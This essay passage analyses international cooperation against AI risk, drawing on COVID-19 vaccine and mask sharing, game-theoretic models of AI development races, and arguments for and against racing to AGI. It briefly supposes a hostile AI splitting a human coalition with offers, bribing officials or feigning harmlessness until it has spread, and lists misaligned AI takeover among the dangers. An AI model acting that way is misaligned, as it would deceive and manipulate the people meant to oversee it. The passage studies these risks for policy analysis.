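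The last condition may be the hardest to meet because an AI, unlike a climate threshold, can make offers. Suppose a state values survival in freedom at 100 and defeat at 0. Joining a coalition would raise the chance of victory from 50% to 70% but subtract 10 from the value of either outcome. Joining is then worth 60 (70 minus 10) and staying out is worth 50, so the state joins. A smaller state that could raise the chance only to 55% would get 45 from joining, so it would stay out even without an offer.

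Now the AI promises the larger state a protected position worth 80 if it stays out. The state should expect to do better by accepting if it thinks the AI is more than 75% likely to keep its word. Many other things would affect whether real governments or companies took such an offer, but the commitment problem that makes peace with an AI so difficult would help hold a human coalition together. By 1942 few governments would have trusted a promise from Hitler, but people might more readily believe an AI that had been helpful and honest for years.

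## What did COVID-19 show about unity against a shared threat?

COVID-19 endangered every country at once, and no government wanted the virus to spread. It killed at least 20 million people, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*. Governments and scientists shared research fairly well, but they were much worse at sharing bad news, and masks and vaccines while these were scarce.

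### Research

In early January 2020 Chinese scientists uploaded the virus's genome to a public database. David Reddy, who heads an international federation of drug makers, says in KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) that sharing the genome is part of why vaccines came so quickly. The American company Moderna settled on a vaccine design by January 13 and injected its first volunteer on March 16. Britain gave the first dose outside a trial on December 8. The previous record for developing a vaccine, set with mumps in the 1960s, was about four years.

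Individual scientists did more than governments to release the genome. Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had the sequence by January 5, and a colleague in Sydney, Edward Holmes, posted it online on January 11 with Zhang's consent. The authorities closed the laboratory for "rectification" the next day. The Associated Press later reported that Chinese government laboratories had also decoded the virus and that officials had withheld the results.

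Drug trials crossed borders too. The World Health Organization (WHO)'s Solidarity trial had enrolled 11,330 patients at 405 hospitals in 30 countries by the time of its first results. It tested four treatments that doctors were already prescribing, including hydroxychloroquine and remdesivir, and found that they did little or nothing to prevent deaths in hospital. But a British trial, RECOVERY, found the first drug to save lives, the steroid dexamethasone. Among patients on ventilators, 29% of those who received it died within 28 days, compared with 41% of those who did not. Dexamethasone was cheap and widely available, so hospitals elsewhere could start using it almost immediately.

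One good clinical trial or vaccine can serve the whole world, whoever produces it. Economists call such a thing a best-shot good, because the largest single contribution determines how much everyone gets. Rivalry does little harm to the supply of such goods and may even help. The United States, China, Russia and several European countries backed competing vaccines, and more than one of them worked.

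### Late warnings

The International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks, already required governments to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a possible international emergency. From January 5 to 17, 2020, China's disease control center registered no new cases from local officials, according to internal bulletins obtained by the Associated Press, although hundreds of patients were appearing in hospitals. China confirmed that the virus was spreading between people on January 20.

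Other governments were then slow to act on the warning. An independent panel, which WHO set up at its members' request, called February 2020 a lost month in its 2021 report because most countries waited to see what would happen. It also concluded that WHO could have declared an emergency on January 22 instead of January 30.

WHO itself became a subject of dispute. Donald Trump accused it of covering up for China, suspended American funding in April 2020, and gave notice in July that the United States would withdraw. Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office.

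### Masks

More than 50 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies by March 2020, according to *Public Healthcare Procurement Strategies in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic*. In *Chinese whispers* (2020), Simon Evenett counted 202 export controls on medical goods and medicines in 91 jurisdictions by early September. France and Germany banned exports of protective equipment even to other EU members. *The Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Trade* describes how Romanian hospitals ran short of intravenous medicines because Serbia, which made them, had closed its borders and restricted exports.

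Meanwhile, 105 jurisdictions took 228 steps to make importing medical goods easier, even though governments were reluctant to export them. However, Evenett found no export curbs on these goods by Canada, Japan, Mexico or New Zealand.

By contrast, only 33 jurisdictions restricted food exports, with 53 measures in all. One explanation Evenett reports is that governments had set up a shared system for tracking food stocks and prices after the 2007–08 food crisis, so they could see that there was enough food. No similar system existed for masks. But demand for masks had also surged, while people were eating about as much as before, so shared data may explain only part of the difference.

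### Vaccines and COVAX

WHO and two international vaccine organizations, Gavi and CEPI, led COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines jointly and distribute them to countries at every income level. By the end of 2020, 190 economies had joined, according to Gavi (2023). Many rich members also bought doses directly from manufacturers. High-income countries, with 14% of the world's people, reserved more than half of the supply, according to an analysis cited in *A new definition for global bioethics*.

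COVAX began with no cash reserves, so it signed contracts late. It also depended on one Indian supplier for nearly three-quarters of its early doses. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the government banned vaccine exports, which left COVAX short of 90 million expected doses, as *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world* recounts.

COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered 957 million, according to *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*. UNICEF's *COVAX* (2022) reports that more than 323 million doses were delivered in December alone. By that month, the poorest countries had received 73 million of the 9.72 billion doses administered worldwide, or less than 1%. Rich countries donated about a third of COVAX's first billion doses, and some donors caused delays by choosing which countries should get them, according to DW's *COVAX delivers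 its billionth COVID-19 vaccine dose*.

The scheme did better later. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had supplied nearly 2 billion doses, and 57% of people in its lower-income members had received two doses, compared with 67% worldwide. But much of poor countries' supply arrived after the worst waves of infection.

### How many lives did this cost?

Researchers have simulated how the pandemic would have gone with fairer vaccination. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) fitted a transmission model to deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, then simulated adding enough doses for countries to meet the international targets for the end of 2021. *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) kept the world's supply fixed and simulated 152 countries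 pooling all their doses from the start of 2021 and sharing them out according to how many people in each were still unvaccinated. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* (Gozzi, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2023) modeled 20 poorer countries separately, up to October 2021.

| Study | Change to vaccination | Further deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues | 20% coverage in COVAX's lower-income members | 156,900 (147,800–165,400) |
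| Watson and colleagues | 40% coverage in every country | 599,300 (577,700–622,400) |
| Moore and colleagues | All doses pooled | 1.3 million |
| Gozzi and colleagues | 20 countries vaccinate at the US rate | 54–94% of each country's deaths |
| Gozzi and colleagues | The same 20 start when the US did, with no extra doses | 6–50% of each country's deaths |

The estimates differ partly because Watson and colleagues' targets were modest, while full pooling would have moved a large part of the world's supply to poorer countries early in the year.

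The ranges in the first two rows understate the uncertainty because they cover doubt about quantities in the model, such as how fast the virus was spreading, but not about whether the model itself was right. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year if official death counts are correct, and 19.8 million if excess deaths are the better guide. Scimex's *COVID-19 vaccinations likely averted 2.5 million deaths between 2020 and 2024* reports that John Ioannidis and his colleagues estimated only 2.5 million for that whole period, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. That is less than the 2.7 million deaths that modelers at Imperial College London estimate COVAX's doses alone prevented, according to Health Policy Watch. If Ioannidis is closer to the truth, fairer sharing would presumably have saved far fewer lives than the table suggests, though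 still many.

### Why governments behaved this way

Models differ on whether sharing COVID-19 vaccines was in rich countries' own interest. If it had been literally true that "no one is safe until everyone is safe", as COVAX's supporters argued, those countries would have shared vaccines out of self-interest. But in Moore and colleagues' simulation of full pooling, high-income countries had about 43% more infections and 22% more deaths unless they kept restrictions in place for longer. In *Optimal COVID-19 Vaccine Sharing Between Two Nations*, the country that makes the vaccine minimizes its own deaths by keeping every dose until its whole population has been vaccinated. Han, Chen and colleagues (2023), however, argue in *How enlightened self-interest guided global vaccine sharing benefits all* that sharing can be in a country's own interest.

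Suppose a rich country has a million doses left after vaccinating its old people. Giving them to young adults at home would save 100 lives. Sending them abroad for old people would save 1,000 lives there and, by slowing new variants, 50 at home. Sending them abroad would save more than ten times as many lives, but a government that counts only its own citizens will keep them.

Vaccine hoarding looks like a prisoner's dilemma, since a government does better by keeping its doses whatever other governments do. Masks may have been closer to a stag hunt. A country that can rely on imports has less reason to ban mask exports, but once its suppliers stop exporting, it has more reason to keep the masks it makes. If so, trust between governments could have prevented many of the bans on mask exports but would have done less to get vaccines shared.

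Countries sometimes bought more doses than they needed as a precaution. Governments signed contracts before anyone knew which vaccines would work, so they ordered several in case some failed. Australia ordered a narrow range and had limited supplies for the first half of 2021. Keeping the surplus after the vaccines had been shown to work is harder to defend.

Domestic politics explains why officials in Wuhan hid cases better than self-protection does, because hiding them endangered their own city. The province was holding its annual political meetings in mid-January, and local officials had more to fear from their superiors than from a disease they may have hoped would fade. In democracies, politicians had to answer to voters. Evenett describes a "blame game" in which senior policymakers attributed shortages to foreign supply chains, and often to dependence on China, instead of admitting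 that demand had surged or that their own export bans had caused shortages abroad.

Governments can also punish each other for honesty. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, Britain, the United States and many other countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. The restrictions may have made sense for each country that imposed them, but they showed other governments that reporting early can hurt the country that does it.

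Distrust between the United States and China led to some behavior that was neither needed for self-protection nor demanded by voters. The UN Security Council took until July 2020 to back the Secretary-General's March appeal for a global ceasefire, largely because the two countries could not agree on whether the resolution should mention WHO. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the US military had used fake social media accounts to discredit China's vaccine in the Philippines when few other vaccines were available there. The campaign was meant to limit China's influence and did not help stop the virus. China also favored partners in its Belt and Road infrastructure program when it donated vaccines, according to *Charity or empowerment?*.

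### Repairs since the pandemic

WHO's members adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. In committee the day before, 124 countries had voted for it, none had voted against, and 11 had abstained. But they reached agreement by postponing the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the products that come from studying them.

Wealthy countries want laboratories everywhere to upload data on new pathogens quickly, for any scientist to use. Many poorer countries remember waiting for vaccines in 2021 and want a guarantee that if they share a sample, they will receive the resulting vaccines and drugs. Some would restrict the data to users who register and sign contracts with WHO. This is a commitment problem, because once a country has released a genome, it has nothing left to withhold if others break their promise. To address this, the agreement would have participating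 manufacturers sign binding contracts that give WHO access to 20% of their production in a pandemic, at least half of it as donations. Negotiators still have to settle in the annex which manufacturers count as participating.

The PABS annex to the Pandemic Agreement was originally due in May 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Another two weeks of talks ended on November 13 without a final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Countries cannot begin ratifying the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and the agreement needs 60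 ratifications to take effect.

Reform of the International Health Regulations has gone further. In June 2024, governments agreed on amendments that created a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency. The amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, but WHO still has no power to send inspectors into a country without its consent or to penalize a country for reporting late.

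The United States rejected the amendments. Trump had restarted the country's withdrawal from WHO on returning to office in January 2025. The withdrawal took effect on January 22, 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. So the country that hosts several of the largest vaccine makers is outside the organization that is supposed to run the new system, although its companies could still sign contracts with WHO.

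### How far the comparison with AI holds

The pandemic killed about one person in 400, so rich governments could put their own citizens first and still expect their countries to survive. They would be less able to do that if a misaligned AI threatened everyone's survival, and Milinski's groups did cooperate more when the risk of losing everything was high. The response to COVID-19 may therefore understate how far governments would unite against a worse danger. But they would have to believe in that danger in time, and in February 2020 many governments failed to act on COVID-19 even though it was already filling hospitals in Wuhan.

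Governments may also be less tempted to hoard than they were during COVID-19, when keeping vaccines helped protect their own people. Hoarding would not protect any country from an AI that was taking over the world. But governments could still hoard chips or AI systems for cyber defense if they feared each other more than losing control of AI.

Other differences between the virus and a hostile AI make the pandemic too encouraging a comparison. The virus could not offer Britain an exemption for leaving COVAX, bribe officials to ignore it, or pretend to be harmless until it had spread, so the pandemic is almost no evidence of whether a coalition could survive an opponent that did these things. In the pandemic, 190 economies joined COVAX, and its richest members made side deals even with no enemy encouraging them.

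During the pandemic, companies and governments competed to produce vaccines, and that competition helped against the virus. With AI, the system they compete to build may itself be the danger. The speed with which rivals produced vaccines was the most encouraging result of the pandemic, but similar speed in building AI could increase the danger. It would help only in research that makes AI safer, and only if developers published their findings and used them. Even then, the incentives would differ, because a patient gains from taking a vaccine, while a developer might lose time by adopting a safety method.

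Late warnings are a bigger problem with AI than with a pandemic. A company that reported dangerous behavior by its AI could lose customers and invite regulation, much as South Africa lost travelers after reporting the Omicron variant. A company could also hide an incident more easily than a government could hide an outbreak, because sick people go to hospitals whatever officials report, while an incident on a company's own servers may leave no trace outside. A government might help by promising not to punish early reports, but it would have to make that promise before it knew what the reports would contain.

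COVID-19 was a serious but survivable disaster, and by late 2026 governments had still not agreed on who must share what. That casts doubt on the hope, held by many people, that an AI accident of that kind would bring governments together. The pressure to agree faded with the pandemic, so an AI danger that persisted might hold their attention for longer. But by March 2020 it was too late to build something like the food-tracking system for masks. Such systems are best built before a shortage or an accident, when governments can exchange information without giving up much.

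## Why would rivals race to build AI they believe is dangerous?

Unlike the spread of the coronavirus in 2020, which no government wanted, a misaligned AI would come from a project its makers hoped would bring them money or power. They might rush it because a rival was close behind. Several models of such races show how competitors can run a high risk of disaster even when they all know about the danger and each responds sensibly to the others.

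### When caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- It chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
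- The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

The larger *µ* is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is a lot if capabilities range from 0 to 1.5 but not much if they range from 0 to 10.

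Suppose there are two teams and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. If both teams have chosen the same *s*, either can consider lowering its own by a small amount *ε*:

1. The cut raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*.
2. Winning gives it *s* on average, and losing gives it *s*(1 − *e*), so winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut therefore gains it *εse*/*µ*.
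3. The team had an even chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. That costs it *ε*/2.
4. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(2*e*). If *µ* is at least 2*e*, they take every precaution.

With *µ* at 1.5 and *e* at 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster and gives each team an expected payoff of 0.375. Both would do better if they took every precaution, since each could then expect 0.5, but either team could gain from there by cutting its precautions slightly.

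### More rivals, more enmity and more information

With *n* teams, the safety level becomes *µ*/(*en*), so it falls as more teams join. A team in a crowded race will probably lose whatever it does, so its own carelessness rarely causes harm, but cutting safety still improves its chances as much as it would with fewer teams. Enmity also lowers the safety level, because it makes overtaking a rival worth more.

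Suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A weak team knows it will probably lose, so it risks little by skimping on safety. Strong teams give up part of their advantage for more safety. This brings the teams' scores closer together, so a small cut in safety lets a team overtake more rivals. In a two-team race with *e* at 1 and *µ* at 1.5, each team's safety level is half its capability. The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety level averages 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

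If every team's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4 and enmity, *e*, is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win by dropping to just under 0.2, and it would prefer a 20% chance of success to certain defeat. If the leader chose 0.4, the second team would have to abandon all its precautions to win, so it would gain nothing by trying. In general, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e* without being overtaken, so the danger is greatest when the race is close.

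These are the chances of disaster when *µ* is 1.5:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

However, extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because it is unlikely that all of them are weak. With enmity at 0.5 and *µ* at 6, the risk falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

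"Enmity" is also a slightly misleading name, because *e* measures how bad a rival's success would be compared with a disaster. A government that thought human extinction ten times worse than losing to China would have an *e* of 0.1, however much it disliked China. In the model, convincing a government that the disaster would be worse has the same effect as making it less hostile.

### When rivals can respond

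In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions once. By contrast, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment and respond to each other. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading AI is more capable than safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They can race at top speed or pace themselves by keeping the leading AI within what safety research can handle.

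Let *α* be the profit growth a firm gains from advancing its own AI at top speed, and *β* the growth it loses when its rival does the same. If both firms race instead of keeping to the safe pace, each firm's profit growth rises by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A firm that slows to the safe pace while its rival races gives up (1 − *g*)*α*. Suppose *α* is 4% a month, *β* is 2%, and safety research moves at half of top speed (*g* = 0.5). Racing together then adds 1 percentage point to each firm's monthly growth, while a firm that slows down alone lowers its monthly growth by 2 points.

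In the simplest version of the model, racing carries a constant monthly risk of disaster, and the outcome depends on how this risk compares with those two numbers:

- Below 1% a month, the firms race.
- Between 1% and 2%, they may race or pace. Both prefer pacing, but neither wants to slow down alone.
- Above 2%, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival kept racing.

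The middle range is a stag hunt. In the range below it, both firms expect to earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so the game is not a prisoner's dilemma. This is close to Karnofsky's view of developers who do not want to slow down. The firms' preference for racing depends on the model's assumption that the only loss they count in a disaster is their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

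Pacing can fail even in the middle range if the firms start too far ahead of safety research. A pause does not remove the danger from existing AI, so the leader would face a long, risky wait while giving up growth, and may do better to keep racing.

Firms can also hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a fixed lag between building a model internally and releasing it, which is when the model starts to earn money and the rival first sees it. A firm that cheats on a slowdown can use that time to build a lead, and it keeps the lead even if its rival then starts racing too. In the example above, suppose the firms discount future profits by 3% a month and the monthly risk is 1.2%. They can keep pacing only if the lag is shorter than about 11 months. At a risk of 1.5%, the limit rises to about 31 months. Above 2%, they can keep pacing however long the lag is, and below 1%, they cannot keep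 pacing even with perfect openness.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms may benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, track it from inside. When firms can see a rival cheating and react, information discourages the cheating. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety only once and can respond to what they learn only by leaving less margin in that choice. Openness therefore seems likely to help rivals who are trying to keep to an agreed pace, and it may do harm where nobody is trying.

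### The prize and the shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, distinguishes two reasons why companies might develop AI faster than they would if they chose a pace together. The first is that they are competing for commercial leadership. The second is that each company endangers all its competitors but considers only the danger to itself.

Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three racing companies go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In the scenario, the transition takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan assumes each company uses half its computing power to make AI more capable, then works out how intense the competition must be for companies to choose to move that fast.

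A catastrophe probability of 75% corresponds to an accumulated hazard of 1.39. Under a common rule chosen to maximize the companies' joint profits, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing company would delay only if the month lowered the hazard by about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Of that 0.083, 0.0025 comes from ordinary impatience, 0.005 from the company counting only a third of the danger it adds, and the remaining 0.075 from competition with its rivals.

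| | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| No prize for arriving early | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

If the prize remained but each company counted all the danger it added, the risk would be 33%. The two causes strengthen each other, since a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger is more drawn to any advantage of speed. Gan also considers companies that publish every discovery immediately. None of them could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies publish late and omit details, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out.

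Restraint by one company achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its capability research to the level the rule would set, the others slow down only partly, from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. Devoting more computing power to safety also has a limited effect without a limit on speed. When every company raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, they respond by racing faster, and the risk falls only to about 54%.

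Gan takes the speed and danger of the race from a scenario, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model shows what incentives would explain such a race, not whether one is happening. The common rule without a time limit nearly halts capability research, with companies spending only 0.06% of their computing power on it. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, and the contest explains less of the difference. But companies still race much faster than they would jointly choose, so the argument does not depend on the 75% estimate.

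### How people behave in a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people race each other, each running a company. They recruited 471 people online and included 338 in their main analysis. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more that round whatever the other player did. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were level.

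Players who won or tied then risked losing everything they had earned. Their risk was a fixed maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. Even the 90% version gave players a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would each get 59. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win the whole prize, with a 10% risk of losing everything, and would get about 99 on average.

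Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction, although people did choose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was 10%, a version the researchers added later. The clearest pattern, from an unplanned analysis, was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. When a player had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the rival raised the odds of the player switching to Unsafe by about 80%.

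The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further behind seem to have been less likely to choose it again. Setbacks hit only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment tested the pressure to keep up with a rival, not the willingness to endanger everyone.

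Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. The models' choices matter if companies or governments come to rely on such systems for advice. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People's choices covered the whole range of patterns the researchers identified, while most of the models showed only a few.

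In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33% of the time) than when it was leading (20%). But GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position. It is also hard to know how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but reconstructed the state of the race only 37% of the time. The differences between models are a reason not to trust any one of them as a guide to what a race requires, and they don't show how a model would act with real weapons or money at stake.

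### The argument for racing

The discussion so far has used an assumed number for the value of winning. Whether real states should race depends on what they would gain, what they would lose and how likely they are to lose control of the AI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, writing that in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies building such systems before authoritarian states do. Amodei has since called for slowing frontier AI development to give safety research time to catch up, so people can hold this view and still want a slower race.

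Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the argument in order to attack it. By AGI they mean AI that can act on its own over long periods and is at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. The argument has four premises:

1. It is possible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.
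3. A country's security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
4. A rival is already racing or probably will.

The first premise makes a race urgent, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not contest it. The argument for the second is that AGI could automate most labor, including research, and that the resulting economic and technological lead would become a military one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. If it could not, the losers could still hold out together and might catch up later, so coming second would be much less frightening.

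If the second premise is true, the third is hard to dispute, since any state would have reason to fear a rival that could dominate it. But the third premise compares a world run by one government with a world run by another, and leaves out the possibility that neither government controls the AI. In that case, it would hardly matter whose laboratory built it.

The fourth premise can be self-fulfilling, because a government that races because it expects its rival to race gives the rival the same reason to do so. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI was under way. They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but argue that such certainty is implausible and that a state can influence what its rival does.

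Supporters of racing have other arguments. AGI that did what people wanted could cure diseases and make everyone richer, so each year of delay would postpone those benefits. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one. Safety researchers may also need more capable AI to study and to help with their work, in which case slowing AI development would slow their research too.

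The last of these arguments seems to me the strongest.

In Gan's calibration, safety knowledge grows every month even if capability stands still. If it stopped growing when capability did, a delay would only expose people to existing dangers for longer, and even a common rule would not slow the companies down. But that would justify advancing only as fast as safety researchers can make use of the new models, not going faster to beat a rival.

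### The argument against

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept all four premises for the sake of argument and still think racing is a mistake, because supporters count too few of the dangers. They list five:

- a misaligned AI takes over
- a group or individual uses an obedient AI to seize power
- a state starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI
- a series of AI disruptions weakens societies until they collapse
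- people gradually hand over power to AI systems until they can no longer take it back

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to deal with the others. If each independently had a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 23%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes the dangers more likely because it leaves less time for careful development and for societies to adapt. Even the probable winner would face most of them. They conclude that racing is against the racing states' own interests, as well as everyone else's.

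### From prisoner's dilemma to stag hunt

People who disagree about racing therefore disagree partly about which game the rivals are playing. Suppose two equally capable states are both being careful at present, and each values this situation at 0. Each values a safe victory at 50, a safe victory by its rival at -50, and anyone losing control of the AI at -100. If one state races alone, the chance of losing control is 10%. If both race, the chance is 15%, and each state is equally likely to win if nobody loses control.

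A state that races alone then expects 90% of 50 minus 10% of 100, which is 35. The first row of the table shows its other payoffs, and each later row changes one belief. The last column shows how confident a state must be that its rival will be careful before the state itself does better by being careful.

| Belief | Race alone | Both race | Careful while rival races | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
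| Starting values | 35 | −15 | −55 | no level is enough |
| Risk is 40% if one races, 50% if both do | −10 | −50 | −70 | 67% |
| Winning and losing matter less (10 instead of 50) | −1 | −15 | −19 | 80% |
| Loss of control costs 600 | −15 | −90 | −105 | 50% |
| Loss of control costs 1,000 | −55 | −150 | −145 | none |

The starting values produce a prisoner's dilemma, since racing is better whatever the rival does. In the next three rows, the game becomes a stag hunt because racing alone is worse than joint restraint. This can happen when a state believes that the risk is higher, that victory is worth less or that a catastrophe would be worse. In the last row, the state should hold back even if its rival races.

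Roussel and colleagues' model of a moratorium on superintelligence finds that a greater fear of losing control can turn a race into a situation where states would pause if they trusted each other to do the same. If states fear it enough, pausing is in each one's own interest. The model assumes that a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. It finds that states are most likely to race when they are nearly level, and that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage or when there is some uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

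In another outcome, the leading state pauses while the one behind keeps racing. The leader expects to win even at a slower pace and would rather avoid the risk, while the other state sees its only chance to overtake. So a large lead may make the leader more careful without making the race safe.

The model shows that a moratorium could serve states' interests, but not that one would now. Roussel and colleagues say that the room for one currently appears limited. Their evidence that this room is growing is mostly expert statements and opinion polls, which may not reflect what heads of government believe. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the policy they defend.

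Even in a prisoner's dilemma, a state may do better by holding back if its rival is likely to copy it. Suppose the rival will certainly race if the state does. With the starting values, racing then gives the state −15, and being careful gives it more if the rival is at least 73% likely to be careful in return. The behavior of the players who answered Unsafe with Unsafe suggests that people do copy their rivals, but a government can do this only if it can see what its rival is doing.

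The two states may also hold different beliefs about the risk. Suppose one accepts the starting values, while the other puts the risk of losing control at 40% if one state races and 50% if both do. The less worried state will race whatever the other does. The more worried state then expects −50 if it joins the race and −70 if it stays out, so it races too, even though it believes the race has a 50% chance of ending in loss of control.

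## Does safety depend on the least careful developer?

Whether one careless party can endanger everyone depends on how the parties' efforts combine. A state's restraint achieves little if a less worried rival races to build AI anyway, but a vaccine can protect people all over the world even if only one company develops it.

### Sums, minimums and maximums

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the amount of a public good is not always the sum of the contributions to it. Let *x*₁ to *x*ₙ be the contributions of *n* parties, and *X* the amount of the good that they all enjoy.

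| Kind of good | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | *X* = *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ | Cutting carbon emissions |
| Weakest-link | *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | Eradicating a disease |
| Best-shot | *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) | Deflecting an asteroid |

If three parties contribute 10, 8 and 3, *X* is 21 when contributions add up, 3 for a weakest-link good, which depends on the smallest contribution, and 10 for a best-shot good, which depends on the largest. Many real cases fall in between. Hirshleifer handled cases between a sum and a weakest link by giving smaller contributions more weight than larger ones.

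In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian works out what parties would contribute if each considered only its own costs and benefits. Suppose three parties would choose 10, 8 and 3 if each had to supply the good alone. For a sum or a best-shot good, the first party supplies 10 and the others free-ride. For a weakest-link good, nobody has a reason to go above 3, because the extra effort would achieve nothing. When parties' costs differ, adding more parties makes a sum more reliable, since a newcomer may have unusually low costs, but makes a weakest-link good less reliable, since a newcomer may have unusually high costs.

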